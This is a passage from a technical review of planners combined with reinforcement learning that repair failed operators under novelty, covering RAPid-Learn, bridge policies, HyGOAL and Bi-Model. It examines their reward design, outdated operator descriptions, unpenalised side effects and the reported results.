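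The agent also favours a set of actions, $\Delta$, while it explores. This set contains the new actions and the failed operator. Including the failed operator makes sense because it often works once another condition is met. For example, a tree breaks if the agent strikes it while holding the axe.

This bias has two versions. The uniform version divides the probability of every action outside $\Delta$ by a constant $\mu$, set to 2, and distributes the freed probability among the favoured actions. For example, if the favoured actions had a combined probability of 20%, it rises to 60%, and that of the other actions falls from 80% to 40%.

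The count-based version uses upper confidence bounds, a standard way of steering a learner towards actions it has rarely tried. If $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ before step $t$, the adjustment is

$$p(a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} p(a) + c\sqrt{\ln t \,/\, N_t(a)} & \text{if } a \in \Delta \\ p(a) - c\sqrt{\ln t \,/\, N_t(a)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The experiments used $c = 0.0005$, which adds about 0.001 to the value of a favoured action tried once in the first 100 steps. The algorithm as written then takes the action with the highest adjusted value, so a bonus this small can change the choice only when the actions were almost tied.

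Both versions depend on the novelty being the cause of the failure. If the trees had hardened for an unrelated reason just as a harmless new object appeared, the agent would spend its early episodes on that object.

### A new behaviour under an old description

When training ends, RAPid-Learn attaches the learned executor to the operator that failed, without creating a new operator or changing the old one. Goel and colleagues say they are working on turning learned executors into symbolic operators, which they call "non-trivial when using function approximators". The function approximator here is a neural network, which computes an output for any state it is given without storing a separate entry for each one, so SPOTTER's method of deriving preconditions from table entries cannot be used.

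*Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang et al., 2025) addresses the missing step. Its method maps a learned executor either to an existing operator, which it then adapts, or to a new one.

In RAPid-Learn, the planner goes on using the old description for a behaviour that may share little with the original. In three of the test scenarios the two compare as follows:

| Failed operator | What the planner's description still states | What the learned behaviour does |
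|---|---|---|
| *break*, when trees need an axe | needs only a tree in front of the agent; yields a log | finds the axe, selects it, then breaks the tree |
| *break*, when trees yield only planks | yields a log | yields four planks and no log |
| *extract rubber*, when only rubber trees give rubber | needs an ordinary tree in front of the agent and a tap in its hand; yields rubber | goes to a rubber tree, places the tap, then extracts rubber |

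The preconditions in the axe row are wrong because they don't mention the axe. In a world without one, the planner would still propose breaking trees, and the agent would discover the problem only when it reached a tree. In the row below, even the listed effect is false, because the planner predicts a log each time it uses *break*, but the behaviour now attached to *break* never produces one.

This can also lead to false frame assumptions. In the model, *break* does not change what the agent holds, but an agent that has just felled a tree with the axe still has the axe selected. Extracting rubber requires holding the tree tap, so a plan that selected the tap, broke a tree and then extracted rubber would be valid in the model but fail in the world.

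The agent also keeps trying the original operator first and runs the learned executor only after it fails. Each time the plan calls for *break*, the agent strikes the tree without the axe, finds no log, and then switches to the learned executor. This wastes a step in the crafting world, but it would matter more if the failed attempt could do damage.

### The rubber tree

The hard version of the rubber-tree scenario is the clearest case of a learned repair that causes a new problem. Ordinary trees stop giving rubber, and a new kind of tree appears. The agent gains a routine for approaching the new tree and an action for placing the tree tap. It can now extract rubber only while standing in front of a tap it has placed next to a rubber tree. The planning model has no fluent for being in front of a placed tap or for standing one cell away from a tree, so it cannot express the solution.

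The agent makes its usual plan and carries it out until *extract rubber* fails. Through trial and error, it learns to stop one cell short of the rubber tree, put the tap down beside the tree, and use *extract rubber* again. It now has rubber, which is the effect of the failed operator, and can plan from there to the goal. It receives a reward of +1000, and the executor counts as a success.

The agent returns to its original plan, in which the next operator is *break*. In the model, extracting rubber only adds rubber to the inventory, so an agent that faced an ordinary tree beforehand still faces it afterwards and can break it for wood without moving. But the agent is actually at the rubber tree, which is unbreakable, so *break* fails and the agent reaches a second impasse.

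Goel and colleagues designed the scenario to test whether an agent can cope "when its learned action executor breaks another operator in the plan". The agent adapts to the second failure as well and completes the pogo stick. The variant with the count-based bias needed about 28,500 steps on average to do this, more than it needed in any other scenario.

The second round of learning may have been avoidable. *Break* still works on ordinary trees, but the agent is in the wrong place because the frame assumption carried over a fluent that the new behaviour had made false. The model has an operator for approaching a tree, so replanning from the agent's actual situation could have sent it to an ordinary tree first. The executor stops only when the planner has established that some plan exists from that situation. The published algorithm returns to the old plan anyway, and when *break* fails, it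 treats the failure as a fault in *break*.

### Which irreversible changes the penalty covers

The penalty of 350 is the only part of the reward that discourages lasting damage. It applies only when the agent reaches a state with the desired effects but the planner can't find a way from there to the pogo stick. This happens, for example, when the agent crafts too many sticks and leaves itself short of wood.

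The reward does not penalize most other damage. For example, two policies might both fetch the axe and return with a log in 30 steps, while one also fells a tree that isn't needed for the pogo stick. Both earn the same reward, so training does not favor the policy that leaves the tree standing, even though felling it would make the next task harder or impossible if that task needed the tree. Goel and colleagues list the assumption of a fixed goal among the limits of their method.

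The planner also uses the old model to check whether the goal is still reachable, so it can accept a state from which the next step fails. This happens at the rubber tree, where the agent receives the full reward for a behaviour that leads directly to another impasse.

*Speeding-up Continual Learning through Information Gains in Novel Experiences*, a 2022 follow-up by Lorang and colleagues, changes the pogo stick recipe to include iron, which the agent can get only by blowing up ore with dynamite. The explosion supplies the iron but also sets the crafting table on fire, so the agent still can't craft anything. Putting the fire out takes five measures of water, and the agent can normally carry only one. It has to discover that a hollow object in the world can hold all five.

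The reward in that study was 0 for reaching the target and −1 for every other step, with no penalty for dead ends. The agent treats the fire as one more novelty to overcome, and it isn't trained to look for a way of getting iron that spares the table. This is no disadvantage in this world, because no such way exists. If there were a second, harmless source of iron, the same reward would favour whichever source was quicker to use.

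Learning from penalties also requires an agent that can recover from its mistakes. In the grid world, the episode ends and the next one begins with the wood restored, but a robot that had used up its materials would not get them back. Goel (2024) lists safety constraints, continuous actions and random outcomes among the things that make adaptation harder on robots.

### Results in five scenarios

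Goel and colleagues tested the rubber tree and four other scenarios:

- In the hard axe scenario, trees break only if the agent holds an axe, which it must first find.
- In the hard fire scenario, the crafting table is burning, and the agent must collect water and spray it on the flames.
- A combined scenario includes both changes in an easier form, with the axe and the water already in the inventory. The agent learns a separate executor for each.
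- In the plank scenario, trees yield planks by scraping and no longer yield logs.

The experiments compared three versions of RAPid-Learn, two with biased exploration and one with plain $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, against two reinforcement learning baselines that had no planner. The baselines were trained on the original task until they succeeded more than 96% of the time, then left to adapt. *Policy reuse* carries over the old policy, while *actor-critic transfer* also carries over the estimates of how good each state is. The step counts of RAPid-Learn and the baselines are not quite comparable, because the baselines adapt a policy for the whole task and RAPid-Learn learns only the part that failed.

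The table gives the average number of steps to adapt, followed by the success rate afterwards over 10 trials of 100 episodes each.

| Scenario | Count-based bias | Uniform bias | Plain exploration | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber tree, hard | 28,500 (95%) | 32,800 (93%) | 37,300 (91%) | did not converge | did not converge |
| Axe and fire, easy | 4,020 (97%) | 4,560 (97%) | 6,930 (98%) | 176,000 (93%) | 808,000 (92%) |
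| Axe, hard | 2,350 (95%) | 1,300 (85%) | 1,490 (84%) | 98,000 (90%) | 557,000 (92%) |
| Fire, hard | 8,610 (98%) | 4,400 (99%) | 5,120 (98%) | 167,000 (90%) | 790,000 (94%) |
| Planks | 6,820 (86%) | 2,010 (87%) | 1,720 (96%) | 68,600 (93%) | 193,000 (94%) |

Every form of RAPid-Learn adapted in far fewer steps than either baseline. The paper reports a gap of two orders of magnitude, which holds for policy reuse. Policy reuse needed 112 to 428 times as many steps as the fastest form of RAPid-Learn. The gap was smaller for actor-critic transfer, which needed 38 to 75 times as many steps in the four scenarios where it converged.

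The case for guided exploration is weaker. Plain exploration was the fastest and most reliable option in the plank scenario, with 96% success against 86% and 87% for the guided forms. The count-based bias was slower than plain exploration in three of the five scenarios, though in one of these, the hard axe scenario, it had a much higher success rate. The uniform bias was faster than plain exploration in four. Both guided forms were faster on the rubber tree, by averages of 5,000 and 9,000 steps, but these differences could easily be chance because each average covers only 10 trials and the standard deviations run from 15,100 to 21,500 steps.

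Guidance seems to matter more when exploration is harder. In a separate test, the researchers removed the ready-made "approach" routines, so the agent had to reach objects by turning and stepping. Plain exploration then failed to converge on the hard fire scenario.

In the hard axe scenario, the two fastest forms of RAPid-Learn succeeded about 85% of the time, less often than both baselines. In each scenario, one of RAPid-Learn's three forms had the highest success rate, but it was not always the same form.

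The paper makes the same choice in its significance tests. They compare success rates at a 95% confidence level, which requires a p-value below 0.05. But the table of tests marks a comparison with policy reuse in the plank scenario as significant at p = 0.0608, although the accompanying text treats that scenario as an exception. The row is labelled as the count-based form, whose success rate of 86% was lower than the 94% for policy reuse. An unpaired test on the published averages and deviations gives 0.0608 for plain exploration against policy reuse, so the label is probably wrong too.

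Two years later, in *NovelGym*, Goel and colleagues tested RAPid-Learn on a longer version of the pogo-stick task, with 13 steps and 28 actions, using a newer learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. The hybrid agents needed between about 66,000 and 264,000 time steps to recover from a failure. Learning to use an axe took about 70,000, roughly 30 times the slowest result for the hard axe scenario in the original experiments. The differences in task and algorithm rule out a direct comparison, but the low counts from 2022 clearly do not hold in every setting.

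The hybrid agents' advantage over transfer learning also shrank. They were faster at learning to use the axe, get past fences around the trees, and trade from one cell away. But on the burning crafting table, the better hybrid agent took 252,000 steps on average, compared with 127,200 for a plain transfer learner, even though the paper's text reports that the hybrids adapted faster to every novelty.

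## Bridge policies: learning a recovery without writing an operator

SPOTTER adds an operator to the planner's model, and RAPid-Learn attaches a new behaviour to an existing operator. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the agent instead learns one policy, called a bridge policy, for getting past whatever stopped the plan, and the planner's model stays as the designers wrote it. The agent plans, acts until the plan fails, follows the bridge policy, and then plans again from the state it has reached.

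In the running example, a robot in a row of grid cells has to turn on a light in the last cell. It has skills for moving left and right and for working the switch. Closed doors stand between some cells, but the planning model doesn't include doors, and the robot has no skill for opening one. It can open a door with two low-level actions, but it has to discover them first.

### The stuck signal

The planner gives the agent a rule that, at every step, returns the next action and a true-or-false signal for whether the agent is stuck. After each skill, the agent passes the new state through the detector and checks whether the next operator's preconditions hold. If a door stops the robot between the second and third cells, the detector still places it in the second. The next operator requires the robot to be in the third, so the signal turns true.

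SPOTTER uses the same test during execution, and here too it misses an unlisted change until a later step depends on it.

### The nearest object

A full state in these environments lists the features of every object. Li and colleagues give the bridge policy only the features of the closest object the robot can interact with when it gets stuck, which in the example is the door. This speeds up learning. It also lets the robot reuse the policy at other doors, because the input doesn't include the length of the row or the number of doors still ahead.

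If a cup stood closer to the robot than the door did, though, the policy would receive the cup's features and no information about the door. Li and colleagues think the rule is unlikely to work in more realistic environments. The policy also can't adjust its behaviour to protect other objects, because it isn't given their positions.

### Handing control back

The bridge policy can choose any of the robot's skills, including the low-level actions, and an extra action, CallPlanner. CallPlanner makes a new plan from the current state and carries it out until the robot reaches the goal, runs out of time or gets stuck again. The learner treats all of this as a single action. The reward is 1 when the goal holds and 0 otherwise.

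SPOTTER and RAPid-Learn both test a state by checking whether the planner can find a plan from it. That test would be useless in the light-switch world, where the model has no doors, so the planner finds the same plan whether a door is open or shut. The agent has to carry out the plan to find out if it works. RAPid-Learn can give its full reward for a state from which the next step fails, whereas CallPlanner earns no reward until the robot is at the goal. The disadvantage of testing a plan by carrying it out is that it uses real steps in the environment, while searching for a plan uses none.

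The discount factor teaches the policy when to hand over. Li and colleagues set it to 0.8, which is low. If the robot reaches the goal on the learner's $n$-th action, the return is

$$0.8^{\,n-1}$$

For a robot stuck at the last door before the light, this gives:

| What the robot does | Actions counted | Return |
|---|---|---|
| opens the door with two actions, then calls the planner | 3 | $0.8^2 = 0.64$ |
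| calls the planner too early, then opens the door and calls it again | 4 | $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ |
| opens the door, then makes ten further moves itself to finish the task | 12 | $0.8^{11} \approx 0.09$ |

The robot does best if it opens the door and then immediately hands control back to the planner. It learns from the returns which states are good to plan from, so nobody has to specify them.

These returns depend only on whether the robot reaches the goal and how few actions the policy takes before it does. The first row is worth 0.64 whether the planner then needs three moves or thirty, as long as the robot finishes in time. A recovery that breaks the door off its hinges earns as much as one that turns the handle, if both take two actions. A side effect lowers the return only if it causes another impasse or puts the goal out of reach. Even then, the lowest possible return is 0, the same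 as for wandering until time runs out. RAPid-Learn, by contrast, penalises a dead end more heavily than a failure to achieve anything.

### Results in three simulated domains

Li and colleagues tested the method in three domains, with eight independent runs of each approach in each domain.

| Domain | Goal | What the model leaves out | Obstacles in a test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light Switch Door | turn on the light at the end of 10 to 20 cells | doors | 2 to 4 |
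| Doorknobs | reach a target room among 4 to 25 rooms | doors | 2 to 5 |
| Coffee | brew coffee and pour it into a cup | the robot must rotate the jug before it can grasp it | 1 |

In the two door domains, the agent converged after about 150 training trajectories. It then solved test tasks that had more doors than the training tasks by alternating between the planner and the bridge policy, once for each door. Coffee has a single obstacle, so it tests learning but not the handling of repeated obstacles.

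In the paper's learning curves, the bridge policy learned from far less experience than a reinforcement learner without a planner. It also did better than both an agent that acted at random when stuck and one that just kept calling the planner.

Two further versions of the agent show where the advantage comes from. In all three domains, the agent without CallPlanner got past the first obstacle in a test task and then got stuck. In Doorknobs, this weakness appeared only in the larger test worlds. The agent earned high rewards during training because the training worlds were grids of two by two rooms, small enough for it to learn the whole route to the goal. The other version received the features of every object instead of just the nearest, and learned more slowly. In Doorknobs, the full state was so large that the method timed out, so Li and colleagues have no result there.

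Li and colleagues explore with plain $\epsilon$-greedy, which they expect to work only when the recovery is short. They also train a single policy for all obstacles, which they say would not be enough in an environment with several kinds of obstacle.

### Robot arms and unsafe actions

*RecoveryChaining* (Vats, Jha et al., 2024) uses a similar design for robot arms. When a hand-written controller fails, a learned policy takes over. It can move the arm in small steps or choose an action that runs the rest of the fixed controller sequence from a given point. That action ends the attempt, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The policy chooses where to rejoin the fixed sequence, and the system does not replan.

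The experiments support making the handover an action. In simulation, the controllers alone succeeded 70% of the time at moving a piece of bread between bins, 51% at placing a box on a shelf, and 38% when the shelf already held other objects. Adding the recovery policy raised these rates to 90%, 83% and 57%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same sparse reward but no handover action barely improved on the controllers, reaching 70%, 52% and 41%. On a physical arm, the learned policy recovered in 14 of 15 trials.

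To limit damage, Vats and colleagues also end an attempt with no reward if the force on the gripper gets too high or, on the cluttered shelf, if the robot topples another object or turns it too far. A policy therefore gets no reward for sweeping the shelf clear. This protects only against damage that the designers listed and the sensors can detect, and in the cluttered-shelf simulation the detector read the objects' positions directly from the simulator.

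Li and colleagues have no equivalent. They write in a footnote that it would be useful to restrict or modify the set of actions where a robot could act unsafely, but they leave this outside the scope of their work. The omission does little harm in their simulated worlds, but it would be serious on a real robot, because the agent explores by trying random actions and the reward does not encourage caution.

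### What replanning gains

After a recovery, the agent reads the fluents from its current state and replans. No operator describes the learned behaviour, so the planner makes no frame assumption about it. If the robot drops something while opening a door, the next plan starts from a state in which its hand is empty, provided the detector has a fluent for that. SPOTTER has to treat unlisted fluents as unknown because it plans ahead, before it can observe their values.

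Li and colleagues argue that replanning lets their agent handle a wider range of environments than systems such as RAPid-Learn, which use the original plan to shape the reward and then return to it. Their evidence is a version of their agent without CallPlanner, but that version also had no help from the original plan. They did not run RAPid-Learn, and they concede that their sparse reward could make learning much slower in complex environments.

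It may also be unnecessary to discard the old plan. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) describes a robot planner that keeps as much of it as possible. When an action fails its check, the planner searches for a short sequence of actions from the current state to some later step of the old plan, and replans completely only if that search fails. It replanned completely only 14 times across 152 successful trials. The planner involves no learning here, but the results suggest that the old plan is often still usable once the agent takes its actual state into account. RAPid-Learn resumes the old plan without doing so, which is why its agent struck an unbreakable rubber tree.

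### What the planner cannot foresee

Since the model never changes, the planner keeps sending the robot into closed doors, and a task with four of them means four failed moves. The planner also can't compare the steps a recovery takes with those of a route that avoids it. Suppose one route to a room takes 10 moves and passes through three closed doors, while another takes 14 moves and has none. Each door adds a failed move and two actions to open it, so the first route really takes 19 steps. The planner still chooses it every time because it takes only 10 steps in the model.

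Two methods give the planner this information. *SLAP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds learned behaviours to the graph that the planner searches. Before the robot acts, the planner simulates each behaviour, counts its low-level steps and picks the shortest path overall. This cut the length of plans by more than half, but it requires an accurate simulator at planning time. *CMAX++* (2020) learns to estimate the value of each action whose outcome the model has predicted wrongly, and the planner uses these estimates when it compares paths. It leaves the model's predictions uncorrected, and the estimates can take many attempts to become accurate.

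The planner also cannot prepare for a recovery. In *Recover, Discover, Plan*, Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Their system, ReSYNC, first learns a recovery skill in much the same way as a bridge policy, counting an attempt as a success if the robot can plan from where the skill ends and reach the goal. It then learns new fluents, such as whether a drawer is open, and writes operators for the skill. They compared ReSYNC with an agent, based on RecoveryChaining, that had the same recovery skills but kept its original planning model and used the skills only after a failure.

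In one domain, a simulated robot learned to pull open a drawer so that it could take out a hammer. The test task was to put the hammer into a closed drawer. ReSYNC succeeded in 96% of these tasks and the agent without new operators in 1%. The order of actions matters because a robot already holding the hammer has to put it down before it can pull the drawer open. A planner with an operator for pulling can open the drawer first.

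Some of this gap comes from the extra practice data that ReSYNC generates to learn its fluents. A version with operators but without that data reached 59%, so most of the improvement came with the operators and a good part of the rest with the data. The agent without new operators did much better on the kind of task both had trained on, where it reached 68% and ReSYNC reached 95%.

Waiting for a failure did even more harm with a physical arm. The robot had to build a tower from blocks, one of which started in the corner of a box. It had learned to work such a block loose after failing to pick it up. In the test tasks, the failure came later, when the robot tried to insert the block into the tower, and by then the recovery skill could no longer fix the problem. ReSYNC's planner predicted that the insertion would fail, so the robot moved the block first.

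Writing operators takes much more preparation than learning a bridge policy. Li, Mishra and colleagues needed a simulator they could reset and a hand-made sequence of tasks designed to provoke failures. After training each recovery skill in simulation, they collected another 300 to 6,400 trajectories to learn the fluents and operators.

The learned descriptions can also go out of date. A skill that pushes a block away from a hammer may nudge a nearby drawer into a position new to the system, and the system's test for "the drawer is open" may then give the wrong answer. In a block-stacking domain, leaving such tests uncorrected as the robot learned new skills lowered success by 39 percentage points on training tasks and 37 on new ones. A bridge policy adds no fluents or operators to the model, so it creates no descriptions that need updating.

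## HyGOAL and Bi-Model: learning operators on a simulated robot arm

SPOTTER and RAPid-Learn both learned in grid worlds, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions. A robot arm, by contrast, can move its gripper by any small amount in any direction at every step. Pierrick Lorang, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues applied the approach to a simulated robot arm with two linked systems, HyGOAL (Hybrid Goal-Oriented Adaptive Learning) in 2024 and Bi-Model in 2025. They tested both on the same task, picking up a can and placing it in a bin.

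As in RAPid-Learn, learning starts when an operator in the plan runs without producing its effects.

### Goals made of fluents

RAPid-Learn trains a new policy from scratch for each failure. Lorang, Goel and colleagues, in *A Framework for Neurosymbolic Goal-Conditioned Continual Learning in Open World Environments*, give the example of a robot that must learn to pick up an apple and later an orange, and so trains two policies for nearly the same movement. HyGOAL's policy takes the goal as an extra input:

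$$\pi(a \mid \tilde s, g)$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the raw state from the sensors and $g$ is a set of fluents, such as "the door is not locked". The same policy can be used for different goals from the same state, and training on one goal can improve its behaviour for a similar one.

The extra input also lets the policy learn from failed episodes. HyGOAL uses hindsight experience replay, which stores each step under the goal the agent was pursuing and again under other goals, recalculating the reward for each. For example, the arm might drop the can it was supposed to place in the bin, then brush against the light switch and turn on the light. That episode counts as a success for the goal "the light is on", so the policy still learns something about working the switch.

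Most goal-conditioned learners define goals as raw states, such as exact positions. Goals made of fluents form a much smaller set, and the planner can work with them directly.

### Trying out a shortcut

At first, the agent accepts any end state in which the failed operator's effects hold. While it explores, it looks for shortcuts, which are other states from which its existing operators lead to the task goal. Whenever the arm reaches a combination of fluents that the agent hasn't tested, the agent makes a plan from there and carries it out. If the plan reaches the task goal, the agent adds that combination to its set of acceptable end states, $G_P$. If not, it records the combination as a dead end and doesn't test it again.

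As with the bridge policies of Li and colleagues, the agent has to carry out the plan to discover the obstacle, because the planner's model does not describe it. In one test, the light goes out and the arm's distance sensors give false readings, but the planner still finds the same plan. Once the arm happens to switch on the light, its old routines work again, and the agent confirms with a trial run that this state is worth reaching.

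The reward treats all acceptable end states alike:

$$r = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } d(\tilde s) \in G_P \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is a fixed positive number. Ignoring discounting, a policy that reaches the light switch on its 60th step earns $R - 59$, while one that gropes its way to the bin in the dark and arrives on its 200th step earns $R - 199$. The agent therefore learns whichever repair takes the fewest steps, and leaves the rest to the planner.

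A trial run is a stricter test than RAPid-Learn's search for a plan, but HyGOAL does not apply it to the end states it accepts at the start. An arm that achieves the failed operator's effects earns the full reward even if it has made the rest of the task impossible, an outcome RAPid-Learn penalises. HyGOAL checks for a plan only after training, when it runs the finished policy, and reports failure if no plan exists.

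A single trial is also weak evidence. The arm's routines occasionally fail by chance, and one such failure rules out a good shortcut for the rest of training. The trials use environment steps too, and the published definition of adaptation time does not make clear whether those steps count.

### What HyGOAL adds to the planner's model

After running the trained policy once, HyGOAL compares the fluents at the end with those at the moment of failure. What it records depends on where the policy ended:

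| Where the learned behaviour ends | What HyGOAL adds | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| the failed operator's effects hold | a new executor for the old operator | unchanged | unchanged |
| they do not hold, but a plan to the goal exists | a new operator with its own executor | the value of every fluent at the moment of failure | every fluent whose value is different at the end |

The preconditions of the new operator in the bottom row specify the value of every fluent, and its effects list every difference the detector reported. For that run, the planner therefore predicts exactly the state the agent observed, and the frame assumption holds for every fluent. For example, if the arm dropped the can while reaching for the light switch, the effects include "the arm does not hold the can".

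(The paper's text gives a slightly different rule from its algorithm, with the whole target state as the effects. When the preconditions are complete and the run ends in the target state, both rules lead to the same prediction.)

The operator is accurate but hardly ever applies, because the planner can use it only when every fluent has the same value as at the original failure, including fluents unrelated to the repair. Numeric fluents, such as the distance from the gripper to an area, have to match too. SPOTTER has a step for shortening its lists of preconditions, but HyGOAL does not. The operator's effects also come from one run, and a policy with several acceptable end states may finish in a different one next time.

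In the other case, HyGOAL has the same weakness as RAPid-Learn. Suppose the operator *reach* fails because a locked door stands between the arm and the bin. The policy learns to unlock the door, push it open and carry the can through. The effects of *reach* now hold, so HyGOAL attaches the policy to *reach* without changing the operator's description. The planner will therefore keep predicting that a locked door stays locked after *reach*, although the policy unlocks it.

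This does no harm at first, because HyGOAL, unlike RAPid-Learn, replans from the detected state after each recovery. The error can matter on a later task, when the new executor runs as an ordinary step of a plan and the agent moves straight on to the next step.

HyGOAL keeps all the executors it has learned for an operator and first tries those suited to the current state, so a new repair does not replace an old one.

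### A driving system with nested skills

The same group used sets of executors in a simulated car. In *Adapting to the “Open World”*, also published in 2024, Lorang, Horvath and colleagues wanted to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old ability while it trains on something new. Their system trains a separate policy for each repair and adds it to the failed operator's set of executors, without changing the operator's description. A new skill can also use earlier ones as its actions, running each for ten steps at a time. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car that had already learned to drive on ice and to pass parked cars faced both at once. It succeeded 58% of the time without further training, about three times the rate of RAPid-Learn. When a change affected a single operator, the system needed about 14 times fewer training steps, but each lasts ten environment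 steps, so it needed closer to 1.4 times less experience. When a change such as a flat tyre affected every operator, the system had no advantage.

### Bi-Model's reward for surprise

HyGOAL finds shortcuts by random exploration. Bi-Model directs exploration with two models that it learns during training: a neural network that predicts the next raw state and a symbolic planning model.

The network supplies a curiosity reward equal to the squared error of its prediction:

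$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \lVert \hat s_{t+1} - \tilde s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The network predicts $\hat s_{t+1}$, and the sensors then report $\tilde s_{t+1}$. If the can ends up 1 cm from its predicted position, the reward is small. If it rolls 30 cm away, the reward is 900 times as large, because it grows with the square of the error. As the network learns to predict an outcome, the reward for that outcome shrinks and the agent moves on to something else.

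This reward leads the agent to explore parts of the environment that it cannot yet predict, including any switch or lock that the novelty has made important. Because a toppled object is hard to predict, the agent also gets more reward for knocking something over than for moving carefully around it, at least until the network has learned how objects fall.

### Operators from observed transitions

While the arm explores, the detector converts each raw state into fluents. Whenever a step changes the fluents in a way the agent has not seen before, Bi-Model stores the states before and after. At the end of each episode, it turns the stored transitions into operators, with the fluents that changed as effects and the fluents that held beforehand as preconditions. Each operator's cost is the number of steps the arm took to bring about the transition.

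Preconditions taken from one transition are far too specific, so Bi-Model merges operators with identical effects. It drops the preconditions on which they disagree and keeps the lower cost. Suppose the arm has switched on the light twice:

| | First time | Second time | Merged operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| the arm holds the can | true | false | no requirement |
| the door is locked | true | true | must be true |
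| the light is on | false, then true | false, then true | false, then true |
| steps taken | 40 | 25 | 25 |

The requirement that the door be locked exists only because the door happened to be locked every time the agent had switched on the light. It disappears as soon as the agent switches on the light with the door unlocked.

Merging can also remove a condition that matters. Suppose a wall has a door and a hatch, and the arm gets through once with only the door open and once with only the hatch open. Both transitions have the effect "the arm is on the far side", but the door and the hatch are in different states in each. The merged operator therefore does not require either to be open, so the planner can use it when both are shut.

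Since the effects come from observation, they include unintended changes if the detector has a fluent for them. SPOTTER, by contrast, lists only what the rest of its plan needs. But Bi-Model records changes step by step, which causes two problems. If the arm bumps a cup and the cup falls a few steps later, Bi-Model records the fall as a separate transition and learns an operator for toppling the cup that has no connection with the bump. And if a movement only sometimes topples the cup in the same step, the two outcomes become two operators. The planner can then choose the operator that leaves the cup standing, even though the arm can't control which outcome occurs.

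### The blocked table

Bi-Model also generalises from one object to others. After picking up an apple, the agent has an operator *pick(?object)* with a variable in place of the apple, so it can plan to pick up an orange it has never touched. Planning researchers call an operator with variables lifted, and one that names particular objects grounded. Lorang and colleagues call the resulting model imaginary because it contains actions the agent has never carried out and may not know how to perform.

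A novelty can make these generalisations false, so the agent builds a new hypothetical model for each novelty and uses the failed operator to restrict it. In their example, the agent fails to carry out *reach(table)* because a closed door is in the way:

| Stage | Operators for reaching places | Where the planner can send the agent |
|---|---|---|
| before the failure | *reach(?location)* | the table, the chair or the kitchen |
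| after the failure | *reach(?location)*, except the table | the chair or the kitchen |
| after the agent has reached the table with the door open | the same, plus *reach(table)* with the precondition that the door is open | the table too, once the door is open |

In the second stage, the agent does not know that the door caused the failure, so it excludes only the destination it failed to reach. It must reach the table by exploring before it can plan to go there again. The new *reach(table)* is a grounded operator, and the planner can rely on it because the agent has seen that transition happen. If the agent has also seen the door change from closed to open, it can plan to open the door and then go to the table.

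The planner can still send the agent to the kitchen, which may lie behind the same door. Lorang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent never tests its lifted operators in the environment. As a partial safeguard, the agent adjusts the costs of the operators in its current plan, dividing them by 1.05 if the average reward over the last five episodes has improved and multiplying them by 1.05 otherwise. After 15 updates without improvement, the cost of a false plan would rise from 50 to about 104 ($50 \times 1.05^{15} \approx 104$), so the planner would choose a sound plan with a cost of 100 instead. The agent eventually gives up the false plan, but the operator that produced it stays in the model.

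The model also grows with every new kind of transition, which slows planning. To save time, Bi-Model replans less often as training goes on, but Lorang and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem. They suggest that future work should aim for fewer, better operators.

### Turning a plan into staged rewards

Bi-Model uses the hypothetical plan to reward progress. If the plan is to turn on the light, pick up the object and put it in its place, the agent receives a reward as it completes each stage, rather than only at the end of the task. These rewards come from a reward machine, which keeps track of the stage the agent has reached. On all other steps, the agent receives the curiosity reward.

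Bi-Model writes the stages in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. With $\mathbf{E}$ for "eventually" and $\mathbf{X}$ for "from the next step on", the paper gives this formula for the example:

$$\varphi = \mathbf{E}(\text{light on}) \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{E}(\text{picked}) \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{E}(\text{placed} \wedge \neg\text{picked})$$

According to the accompanying text, the stages must happen in sequence, but the formula as printed does not require that. An agent that picked up and placed the object in the dark and then turned on the light would satisfy it. Each stage needs to sit inside the one before:

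$$\mathbf{E}\big(\text{light on} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{E}(\text{picked} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{E}(\text{placed} \wedge \neg\text{picked}))\big)$$

The notation also includes $\mathbf{G}$ for conditions that must hold throughout. Lorang and colleagues reserve it for fluents that stay true over the whole plan. Used this way, it would be the only part of Bi-Model that discourages side effects, because an agent that made such a fluent false would violate the formula. It would not discourage the agent from making a false fluent true, such as "the cup is broken". Their worked example does not use $\mathbf{G}$.

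### What Bi-Model returns to the planner

The agent uses the hypothetical model only to aid training. The model's operators have no executors, and the agent discards the model when the next novelty arrives. A final step, named Abstract in the algorithm, turns the trained executor into an operator that the planner can use. Lorang and colleagues do not define this step, writing only that the agent adapts an existing operator or adds a new one, following HyGOAL.

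If Abstract works as it does in HyGOAL, the planner receives either the old description with a new executor or a new operator whose preconditions are the entire fluent state at the failure. Neither would contain the merged preconditions or the variables that Bi-Model learned during training. The agent in the table example would have learned that the door must be open, but the planner's permanent model could still contain *reach* without that condition. The word "adapt" suggests that Bi-Model changes the old description, but no line of HyGOAL's algorithm changes it.

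The evidence that Bi-Model corrects the planner's model is therefore weaker than its method of observing transitions suggests. That method records side effects in a model the agent later discards. The permanent operator is certain to include them only if Abstract creates a new operator by HyGOAL's rule, and the published results do not separate those cases from those where an existing operator gained an executor.

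### Five changes to a pick-and-place task

The test uses RoboSuite, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The arm's controller sets the movement of the gripper in three dimensions and how far it opens. HyGOAL's planner has only three operators, *pick*, *reach* and *place*, and all five novelties interfere with *reach*:

- Hole: a wooden plate covers the bin, and the arm has to pass the can through a hole in it.
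- Elevated: the bin is 15 cm higher than before.
- Obstacle: a pole stands between the pick-up area and the bin.
- Locked door: a door blocks the way. The arm has to unlock it by moving through a sensor zone and then push it open.
- Light off: the distance sensors give false readings, except for the distance to the light switch.

The researchers introduced one novelty at a time and ran each agent with 10 random seeds. Each episode lasted at most 1,000 steps. Every 20,000 steps, they measured the success rate over 20 episodes. They stopped training when the rate exceeded 80% or after 500,000 steps.

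Pure reinforcement learning never succeeded under any of the novelties, even though its policy had already learned the original task. Replanning without learning also scored zero.

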